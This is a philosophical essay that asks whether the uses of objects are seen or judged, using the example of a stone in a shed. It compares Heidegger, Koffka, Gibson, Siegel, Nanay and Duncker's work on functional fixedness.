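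Heidegger argues that people first encounter an object as useful and reach the merely present object only by going beyond the useful one. He therefore rejects the obvious alternative, that they perceive a neutral object and then add a use to it based on their own interests. He also objects that philosophers who speak of things "invested with value" haven't explained what this investing is.

The reply depends on a convincing description of experience. Few people who reach for a door handle start by perceiving a metal object of a certain shape. But a psychologist could accept this and still hold that the brain works out the shape first, and that only the finished result reaches awareness. Heidegger isn't discussing that kind of process, so his argument can't rule it out. He also grants, at least provisionally, that there can be something ready-to-hand only because there is something present-at-hand,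 but he questions whether this makes readiness-to-hand less basic.

The stone in the shed can be ready-to-hand even though nobody made it. Heidegger includes natural things, saying that people encounter a wood as timber and a mountain as a quarry. The stone can serve as a hammer because there are nails and boards, and as a doorstop because there are doors. On his account, the two people's purposes determine which part of a shared network each takes up, but neither purpose could give the stone a use without that network. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in his commentary *Being-in-the-World*, concludes from this that a chimpanzee's stick isn't equipment, even though the chimpanzee uses it to get something.

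### When the hammer breaks, or isn't there

People often summarise Heidegger as saying that a broken tool turns into a mere thing. His text is more careful than that. He distinguishes three kinds of disturbance, which would look like this in the shed:

| Disturbance | Heidegger's term for how things then appear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool or material is unusable | Conspicuous | The stone cracks at the first blow |
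| Something is missing | Obtrusive | There is no hammer, so the nail and the board just lie there |
| Something stands in the way | Obstinate | The door keeps banging and needs attention first |

In all three cases, presence-at-hand becomes apparent. But Heidegger says that a damaged tool "is still not just a Thing which occurs somewhere". It is still a tool, to be repaired or pushed aside. When an item is missing, he describes the remaining things, which nobody can do anything with, as "just present-at-hand and no more". A nail and a board without a hammer therefore come closer to being mere things than a broken hammer does.

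Heidegger treats unusable or missing tools mainly as evidence that people have the whole network of tools and purposes in view all along, even though they don't attend to it. In ordinary work, nobody thinks about what a hammer is for. He points out that people discover a tool is unusable by trying to use it, not by inspecting its properties. The purpose it was serving and the rest of the workshop then become explicit. When a tool is missing, its user notices for the first time what it went with.

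The evidence shows that the carpenter was relying on the hammer, but not that relying on it was a way of perceiving it. Someone who reaches the till and finds their wallet missing also discovers that they had been counting on having it, though they hadn't been perceiving it. This may not be a problem for Heidegger, since he is describing how people deal with things, and perception is only part of that. But his account supports a claim about perception less strongly than it first seems to.

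The account also leaves out how the person in the shed settles on the stone once the missing hammer has shown what sort of thing is needed. Heidegger explains how a familiar tool shows up as useful, but says much less about how an unfamiliar object comes to replace it.

### Koffka and Gibson disagree about a postbox

The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka thought that an object's usefulness depends directly on the observer's need. According to Gibson's *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), Koffka held that things have a "demand character", a felt pull towards some action, which people experience as immediately as colour. A postbox has this character for someone with a letter to post and loses it once the letter is posted. Kurt Lewin, another psychologist of the period, described similar forces as arrows that push a person towards or away from an object.

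The postbox's pull changes with the observer's need while the metal box stays the same, and the pull is not one of the box's physical properties. Koffka therefore distinguished the physical postbox from the postbox as the observer experiences it, and assigned the pull to the second.

James Gibson, an American psychologist, thought this doubling of the postbox was a mistake. He introduced the noun *affordance* for what the environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A surface that is horizontal, flat, large enough and rigid affords support. If it is also at knee height, it affords sitting. These properties can be measured, but they have to be measured relative to the animal. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, and water that holds up an insect doesn't hold up a horse. An adult can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. Gibson concluded that an affordance is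 neither simply physical nor simply mental, so we don't need a second postbox to account for it.

Unlike Koffka, Gibson holds that an affordance doesn't change when the observer's need changes. Need can determine whether the observer notices the affordance, but the object "offers what it does because it is what it is". Gibson says that everyone above the age of six knows what a postbox is for, and he warns against confusing this perception with the temporary attraction that a postbox has for someone with a letter.

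For Koffka, the stone has one demand character for the person with the nail, another for the person at the door, and none for a visitor who has no use for it. Gibson holds that the purpose of the moment doesn't change what there is to perceive, so the stone affords both uses, and many others, to all three people. His list of uses for a stone includes missile, paperweight, bookend, hammer and pendulum bob, which he says are all consistent with one another.

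Gibson also says that perceiving an affordance doesn't require classifying the object. This is plausible for a stone, since a person can see that it would fit in the hand without having a word for it. Gibson counts a stick as "a sort of rake" when a caged chimpanzee pulls in a banana with it. He and Dreyfus disagree here, because the chimpanzee can use the stick as a rake but doesn't take part in a practice of using rakes.

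On Gibson's own account, however, a postbox affords posting only to letter-writing people "in a community with a postal system", and they perceive this when they identify it *as* a postbox. Identifying it this way is classifying it. A disused postbox can look exactly like a working one, so the light it reflects can't specify whether anyone will collect the letters. Gibson's theory therefore suits uses that depend on the body much better than those that depend on a social practice.

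### Affordances and solicitations

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), a further difficulty is that a typical situation contains thousands of affordances, and people notice few of them. For example, you could crawl under your chair or throw the device you are reading on across the room, but you probably hadn't noticed either affordance. If perceiving the world means perceiving its affordances, something has to explain why people miss so many.

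In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein distinguish affordances from *solicitations*. They define affordances by the abilities available in a form of life, the settled ways in which a group of people or animals lives. A solicitation is an affordance that is relevant to an individual in a particular situation and draws that individual to act. Withagen and colleagues make a similar distinction between affordances and invitations, according to OECS.

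Let F(o, a, s) mean that object o affords action a to subject s, and let S(o, a, s, g) mean that o solicits a from s when s has goal g. Only S depends on the goal. In the shed, F(stone, hammering, s) holds for both people, while S(stone, hammering, s, g) holds only for the one whose goal is to drive in the nail. Once the nail is in, the stone no longer solicits hammering, though it still affords it.

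Philosophers disagree about what an affordance is. According to OECS, the standard view since 1981 treats it as a disposition of the object, like the fragility of glass, paired with an ability of the animal. Others treat it as a relation between the object and the animal. The dispute makes little difference here, since neither account includes the animal's goal.

Most of the disagreement between Koffka and Gibson now disappears, because Koffka was describing solicitations, which change with need, while Gibson was describing affordances, which don't. The notation doesn't settle whether the stone looks different to the two people when it solicits different actions, or whether they see the same thing and only feel inclined to do different things with it.

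Experiments on affordances mostly concern the body. According to OECS, Warren (1984) asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights, and their answers were correct and depended on their leg length. Mark (1987) found that people quickly adjust such answers when their abilities change. These results are good evidence that people take their own bodies into account. But because people were asked whether they could climb the stairs, the results don't show whether people see climbability or judge it. As described, neither study gave people a new purpose.

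### Is the use of a thing seen or judged?

Philosophers have framed this as a question about which properties visual experience presents. Siegel and Byrne, in *Rich or Thin?*, start from a list that includes colour, texture, shape, spatial relations, brightness and motion. According to the *Thin View*, visual experience presents only the properties on that list. On this view, both people in the shed see a grey object with a certain shape in a certain place. One judges that it would work as a hammer, and the other that it would work as a doorstop.

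Susanna Siegel has argued for the opposing *Rich Content View*. In her book *The Contents of Visual Experience*, as quoted in the discussion *Siegel's Contents*, she holds that the contents of visual experience aren't limited to properties such as colour and shape. In her debate with Byrne, she describes stepping into a lift where a stranger tenses up, clutches his belongings and won't meet your eyes. His discomfort seems palpable, and the question is whether you see it or only infer it from how his body moves.

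Siegel's main argument compares two experiences of the same thing. Nanay (2011), in *Do We See Apples as Edible?*, sets it out for someone who looks at a pine tree before and after a course on recognising trees:

1. The person's overall experience of the tree is different after the course.
2. If so, the visual experience itself is different, and not only the thoughts that go with it.
3. If the visual experience is different, it presents different properties.
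4. The properties that differ include belonging to a kind, such as being a pine tree.

It follows that vision can present an object's kind. A defender of the Thin View could dispute the second step by saying that only the person's thoughts have changed. Bence Nanay accepts the first three steps for the sake of argument and disputes the fourth.

Siegel had already considered the objection that the course might have taught the person to see a more complex overall shape, which would still be a thin property. She answers with the example of a man who has an unusual way of looking doubtful. Once you know him, his face looks different to you when he makes that expression, although it seems unlikely that you see different colours and shapes in it than before.

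Nanay thinks this answer overlooks attention. Even if the eyes and the early visual system register the same shapes and colours before and after, the person may attend to different ones. Someone who knows pines looks at the cones and the way the needles are bundled, and someone who knows the man looks at his forehead and his slightly raised eyebrows. The gorilla experiment shows that attention can greatly change what people experience, so a change in which thin properties they attend to could explain the whole difference.

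### Does the argument work for usefulness?

Nanay takes no side on whether people see something as a table, but he argues that they sometimes see things as edible or climbable. He calls these *action-properties*, meaning properties that perceivers can't fully describe without mentioning their own actions. He thinks Siegel's argument succeeds if action-properties replace kinds in it.

His claim covers only some actions. He doesn't think anyone sees an election as winnable, for example. He also allows that we can be wrong, since something can look edible when it isn't.

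One of Nanay's examples is a person running for a bus with a lamppost in the way. The fact that the lamppost is an obstacle may be more salient to the runner than its colour or shape. Nanay acknowledges that the example shows only that people experience things as having action-properties, not whether they do so in perception or in thought.

The term also covers two of the possibilities that the stone example was meant to distinguish. Whether a tree is climbable for me depends on the tree and my climbing skills, and it stays climbable when I don't want to climb it. The lamppost is an obstacle only while I am trying to get past it. Being climbable is like an affordance, whereas being an obstacle depends on my current purpose, so an argument that people see things as climbable wouldn't establish that they see them as obstacles.

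Nanay's objection also applies to the shed example. The person with the nail presumably attends to the stone's hard edge and to whether it will fit in the hand, while the person at the door attends to its flat side and bulk. Their experiences may well differ, but attention to different thin properties would explain that, as it did in the pine tree example. The shed example therefore can't show that anyone sees a use.

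A better pair would have different purposes that direct attention to the same features. Someone who wants to throw the stone to scare off a fox could replace the person at the door. Hammering and throwing both require something hard that fits in the hand. If the two people attend to exactly the same shape, size and texture and the stone still looks different to them, attention to different features can't be the reason, and a difference in action-properties becomes a serious candidate.

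A defender of the Thin View could still reply that the arm gets ready for a short, repeated blow in one case and for a long swing in the other, and that people may feel this readiness. The difference would then lie in how their bodies feel, not in how the stone looks. It is hard to see how introspection alone could separate the two. The second step of the original argument, which Nanay granted, rules this reply out, so the repaired argument depends on that step.

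The problem is harder for solicitations, which are experiences in which the surroundings seem to compel a person to act in a certain way. Siegel (2014), in *Affordances and the Contents of Perception*, asks what these experiences mean for the idea that perception is centrally a matter of representing the world. A representation can be accurate or inaccurate. If the stone looks as if it would drive in a nail but crumbles when used, its appearance was inaccurate. If the stone draws someone to pick it up, it is less clear what would make that pull inaccurate. The pull may present the stone as the thing to use now, or it may be an urge that presents nothing.

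### Can usefulness reach the eye?

The Thin View is appealing largely because light seems to carry information about shapes and colours but not about uses. Gibson imagines a sceptic who says that you can see the colour of a fruit but have to taste it to find out whether it is good to eat. He answers that we can see a combination of visible features as readily as a single one. A person who can see that a surface is flat, rigid and level with their own knees can already see everything relevant to whether they can sit on it.

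This is a good answer for uses that depend on the body. People can see the stone's size relative to a hand, and its texture gives some indication of how hard it is. But they can't tell by looking at the stone whether it will crack, or anything about the nail. Someone who needs a hammer has to relate the stone to a purpose that its appearance doesn't indicate. The sceptic could concede that people see that the stone is graspable and still insist that they infer that it would do for this job.

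Gibson also claims that infants notice a thing's affordances before they distinguish its colour and form, and that adults normally attend to what they can do with an object rather than to its separate qualities. If he is right, people can't be inferring uses from qualities they haven't yet noticed. But the inference might use information that a person's visual system has registered without the person noticing, so an opponent could accept Gibson's description, just as a psychologist could accept Heidegger's.

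Errors might help decide the question. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists in people who know about it, so it seems to affect how the lines look and not what people judge. A similar test for usefulness would need something that keeps looking useful, or dangerous, to someone who knows that it isn't. Gibson describes a promising case in which researchers extended a sheet of strong glass over a drop, so that the drop was safe to cross but still looked like an edge. Many crawling infants patted the glass and still wouldn't go out on it.

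The infants had felt a solid surface but continued to behave as if there were none, and they are very unlikely to have inferred the danger by reasoning. Yet a defender of the Thin View can say that they saw depth, which is a spatial property, and that depth frightened them. The same reply applies to the stone. If it turns out to be painted foam, it will probably still look hard, and it may still look like something to hammer with. But its looking hard is enough to explain why a person who knows better is still tempted to use it. An illusion of usefulness nearly always comes with an illusion about some simpler property, so the fact that the illusion persists doesn't by itself support either side.

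### A use that hides another use

The psychologist Karl Duncker studied what happens when a problem requires people to use a familiar object in a different way. In his best-known task, people had to attach candles to a door using tacks, matches and small cardboard boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as platforms. People found this solution more often when the boxes were empty than when they held the candles, tacks and matches. Duncker called the difficulty of seeing a different use for an object *functional fixedness*.

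The result counts against a simple version of Koffka's view. People in both groups needed a platform, so if a need were enough to give a suitable object its demand character, the full boxes should have attracted them as much as the empty ones. Evidently, people with a purpose don't always see a useful object as useful. Koffka could reply that a need is necessary but not sufficient, though he would then have to say what else is required.

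Gibson's theory allows for this result but doesn't explain it. A full box affords support once someone empties it, so on his account the affordance was there and people failed to notice it. But he says that noticing an affordance depends on the observer's needs, and both groups had the same needs.

Heidegger's account seems to fit best, since what people take an object for depends on its place among other objects. A box with tacks in it belongs with the tacks. However, the experiment isn't evidence for the power of standing practices in particular, because an empty cardboard box is just as much a container by custom as a full one. The difference was in what the box was being used for at that moment. So the current arrangement of things can hide a use, in addition to any effect of what people have learned about what boxes are for.

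Here too, it remains open whether people see an object's uses or judge them. The success rate can't show whether people with the full boxes failed to see them as possible platforms, or saw that the boxes were flat and rigid but didn't think of emptying them.

The shed example can be used to apply Duncker's idea to purposes that change. One person could hammer with the stone for ten minutes while another only walks past it, before the door starts to bang. Both would then have the same purpose and the same physical abilities. If the person who hammered takes longer to think of using the stone as a doorstop, then the earlier purpose is still affecting which uses that person notices. Testing whether it also affects how the stone looks would require a measure that doesn't depend on what people think of doing with it.
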